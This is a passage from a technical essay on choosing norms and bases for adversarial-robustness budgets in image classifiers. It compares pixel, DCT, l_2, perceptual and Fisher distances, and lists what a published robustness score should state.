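One practical advantage of pixels as coordinates is that they all have the same range, so a single ε is the same fraction of the range for each pixel. This isn't true of DCT coefficients. In one channel of a CIFAR-10 image, the coefficient of the flat pattern can be anywhere from 0 to 32, while many high-frequency coefficients of a typical photograph are close to zero. A change of 0.03 is negligible for the flat pattern's coefficient but may be larger than the entire value of a high-frequency coefficient.

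An l_∞ bound on pixels still holds after the pixel values are clipped to the valid range, whereas one on DCT coefficients may not. Some real errors also arise pixel by pixel, such as rounding when a file is saved and electrical noise in a camera sensor. However, most cameras record one colour at each sensor site and estimate the other two from neighbouring sites, and many then save the picture as a JPEG. Both steps can spread an error across several pixels.

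Almost a hundred networks on one leaderboard can be compared because their developers accepted the same norm, radius and axes, but that doesn't show that this convention measures the right thing. When Faghri and colleagues tested leaderboard networks with attacks whose size was limited in the Fourier basis, networks with very different scores under pixel attacks withstood perturbations of similar size.

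The main argument against measuring perturbations in the pixel basis is that pixel norms don't track how visible a perturbation is. Awasthi and colleagues show this in their paper on certificates and low-rank projections. They took CIFAR-10 images, picked k DCT coefficients at random, and changed each by up to c/√k. They chose c so that the perturbation's l_2 norm stayed roughly the same for every k and no pixel value changed by more than 0.09. Changing a single coefficient produced a visible pattern across the image, and the change became harder to see as they spread it over more coefficients.

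These are example pictures rather than measurements with viewers, and 0.09 is almost three times the usual 8/255. They still show that two changes of similar length within the same pixel l_∞ bound can look very different. A bound on DCT coefficients would exclude the most visible of these changes.

An l_∞ bound in the DCT basis would not exclude every visible change, since a radius of 0.06 comes very close to allowing a white dot on a black background. Awasthi and colleagues suggest that an imperceptible perturbation should be small in the DCT basis, "perhaps in addition to being small in the pixel basis". The attacker would then have to satisfy both bounds. Training a network to withstand attacks in either basis is stricter, because the attacker needs to satisfy only one bound.

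### When a small change alters the correct answer

Pixel norms can also fail because a perturbation within the budget can change what the picture shows. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for changes to MNIST digits that make people read a different digit. Their automated method finds a training image of another class that is close to the original after a small shift or rotation, then moves the original towards it within the budget. They counted an attempt as successful if at least 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit.

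| l_∞ radius | Success rate, automated changes | Success rate, changes made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. Its predictions matched the human labels on 60% of the digits altered automatically and 12% of those altered by hand. The certificate was valid, but the network's prediction was wrong when it stayed the same after the digit had changed. A higher robustness score at this radius can mean that a classifier is less sensitive to the features people use to read the digit.

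Changing the basis cannot solve this problem completely. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the true labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone with an aligned distance and one labelled example from each class could classify every image correctly by finding the nearest example. No l_p norm in any orthonormal basis is likely to be aligned with the true labels for photographs.

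However, a budget can be useful even with an imperfectly aligned distance, as long as the radius is small enough that no allowed change alters the correct label. An l_∞ radius of 0.4 on MNIST is about thirteen times the 8/255 that RobustBench uses for CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks had become robust to large perturbations, and they expect the same problem elsewhere as robustness improves. Their argument is therefore a reason for caution about large radii, but weaker evidence against a score at 8/255.

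### l_2 as the basis-free choice

The l_2 norm is the same in every orthonormal basis, and training against it seems to help with other attacks. In 2019 experiments, Kang and colleagues averaged the UAR scores for six attacks (l_1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor). The best network trained against pixel l_∞ changes scored 42.3, and the best one trained against l_2 changes scored 50.7. Training against both norms took twice the computation and raised the score only to 50.9. As the l_∞ training radius rose from 4 to 32, the score under l_∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the average over the same six attacks fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

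The later benchmark allows a more direct comparison between bases. The networks below are from Kaufmann and colleagues' results on the full ImageNet. ConvNeXt-V2-large is a newer convolutional network trained on more data, without adversarial training.

| Network | Unaltered images | Pixel l_∞, 4/255 | JPEG l_∞ | Average of eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
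| ResNet-50, pixel l_∞ training, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 6.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50, l_2 training, radius 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 39.7% | 13.9% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 87.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.2% |

The l_∞-trained ResNet-50 scores 5 points higher than the l_2-trained one when the bound is on pixels, but 33 points lower when the bound is on JPEG coefficients. The l_2 training radius of 5 is below the equal-difficulty radius of about 6.3, so a larger training budget does not explain the l_2 network's advantage. Part of the explanation may be that l_2 training does not favour the pixel axes. Architecture and training radius evidently matter too, because a ConvNeXt trained against pixel l_∞ changes of 4/255 scored 39.0% under the JPEG attack.

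ConvNeXt-V2-large has the highest average in the table despite scoring zero under both l_∞ attacks. The other seven attacks include pixelation, overlaid polygons and wood-grain patterns, and a network can resist these without resisting small coordinate changes in any basis. An average over many kinds of attack therefore cannot replace a test in a second basis.

The l_2 norm is the same in every orthonormal basis, but that does not make it a good measure of how visible a change is or how much it alters an image's meaning. In one ImageNet example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple is a change of l_2 length 19, while random noise of the same length leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise. The l_2 norm gives every direction the same weight, but people are more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others.

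The l_2 norm also depends on conventions. Dividing each colour channel by its standard deviation, as much training code does, changes l_2 lengths, and so does converting to JPEG's colour channels. The l_2 length of a uniform change also grows with image size. Brightening every pixel value by 1/255 has an l_2 length of 0.22 for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.5 for a 224 × 224 image, while its pixel l_∞ norm is 1/255 for both.

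### Distances based on perception or on a model's outputs

A perceptual distance compares two images by the hidden activations they produce in a fixed reference network. If φ(x) denotes the activations for image x, the distance between x and x + δ is the l_2 norm of φ(x + δ) − φ(x), usually with some weighting of the activations. For small δ this is approximately ‖Jδ‖₂, where J is the matrix of derivatives of φ at x. The perturbations within a small budget therefore form approximately an ellipsoid, which is longer in directions that change the activations less.

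When images are rewritten in an orthonormal basis Q, the perturbation δ becomes Qδ and J becomes JQᵀ, so Jδ stays the same. A distance computed from Jδ therefore does not depend on the basis. Unlike l_2, it can also be larger for a visible cosine pattern than for faint noise with the same l_2 norm.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested adversarial training with such a budget on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Average accuracy under the eight attacks was 26.2%, compared with 22.6% for the best network trained against an l_p budget. Adding a penalty on variation in the network's high-level features raised the average to 29.5%. Perceptual attacks can also expose weaknesses that an l_2 score misses. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) reports a CIFAR-10 network that scored 66.65% under the l_2 attack it had trained on, but 3.65% and 0.49% under two attacks bounded by LPIPS, a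 perceptual distance computed with AlexNet.

The size of that drop depends on the chosen LPIPS radius. The reference network can also be fooled like any other neural network, so an attacker may find a picture that looks very different to people but has nearly the same activations. A perceptual distance in effect replaces the choice of basis with the choice of a network, so two laboratories with different reference networks would be using different budgets.

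Fisher information gives another distance that doesn't depend on the coordinates. Suppose a model assigns probability p_c(x) to class c. For a small perturbation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predictions before and after, a standard measure of how much probabilities have changed, is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}F\delta,\qquad F=\sum_c p_c(x)\,\nabla\log p_c(x)\,\nabla\log p_c(x)^{\mathsf T}.$$

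In basis Q, the matrix F becomes QFQᵀ and the value of the formula stays the same. This also holds for linear maps that stretch the input, even though they change l_2 lengths.

Using the Fisher distance as an attack budget is circular if the class probabilities p come from the classifier under test. Limiting how far the predictions may move then limits the attack's success by definition, and an unstable classifier gets a smaller budget in the directions where it is weak. Taking p from a separate reference model avoids the circularity, but the distance still ignores most directions in the image. Because the class probabilities add up to 1, the Fisher information matrix F has at most nine independent directions with nonzero values when there are ten classes. In the remaining directions, at least 3,063 for a CIFAR-10 image, every change has a length of zero, however visible it is. Fisher information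 is therefore better suited to describing where a model is sensitive than to limiting an attacker, unless a second bound covers the remaining directions.

### What a robustness claim should state

Since no single distance suits every purpose, a published score needs enough detail for a reader to know which attacks it covers:

- the data set, the network, and any rescaling of the images before the bound applies;
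- the norm and the coordinates it applies to, including how the transform is scaled if these are not pixels;
- the radius and the scale of the values, such as 0 to 1 or 0 to 255;
- any further limit on the attacker, such as the valid pixel range, and whether the bound still holds after clipping;
- the attack, with its number of steps and restarts and any adaptation to the defence, or else the type of certificate;
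- the budget used in training, if it differs from the one used in the test;
- for comparisons between norms or bases, the rule for matching radii and the scores at several radii;
- the date of any leaderboard figures.

A paper that releases its network also lets others move the budget to a new basis and compute the score themselves.

*Auto-ART* (2026), which presents software for automated robustness tests, meets several of these requirements in its table of RobustBench scores for ten CIFAR-10 networks. It gives the norm, the radius of 8/255, the attack and the date of the leaderboard snapshot (March 2026). It doesn't name the coordinates, but they are clear from RobustBench's convention.

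Some of the table's details don't match the RobustBench leaderboard. The table's title describes the networks as the top ten, but four of them ranked 12th, 13th, 18th and 19th on RobustBench in April. One row gives a WideResNet-28-10 an accuracy of 87.33% on unaltered images and 64.58% under attack. RobustBench lists 60.73% under attack for that network, and 64.58% for a larger network from the same paper.

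*Auto-ART* also reports an average "multi-norm worst-case gap" of 23.5 percentage points across the ten networks. Readers need the radius for each norm to interpret this gap. Adding an l_2 attack with a radius of 0.031 to the l_∞ test could not lower any score, because the l_2 ball lies inside the l_∞ cube. With a radius of 1.74, the ball would contain the cube, and the l_2 attack alone would determine the worst case.
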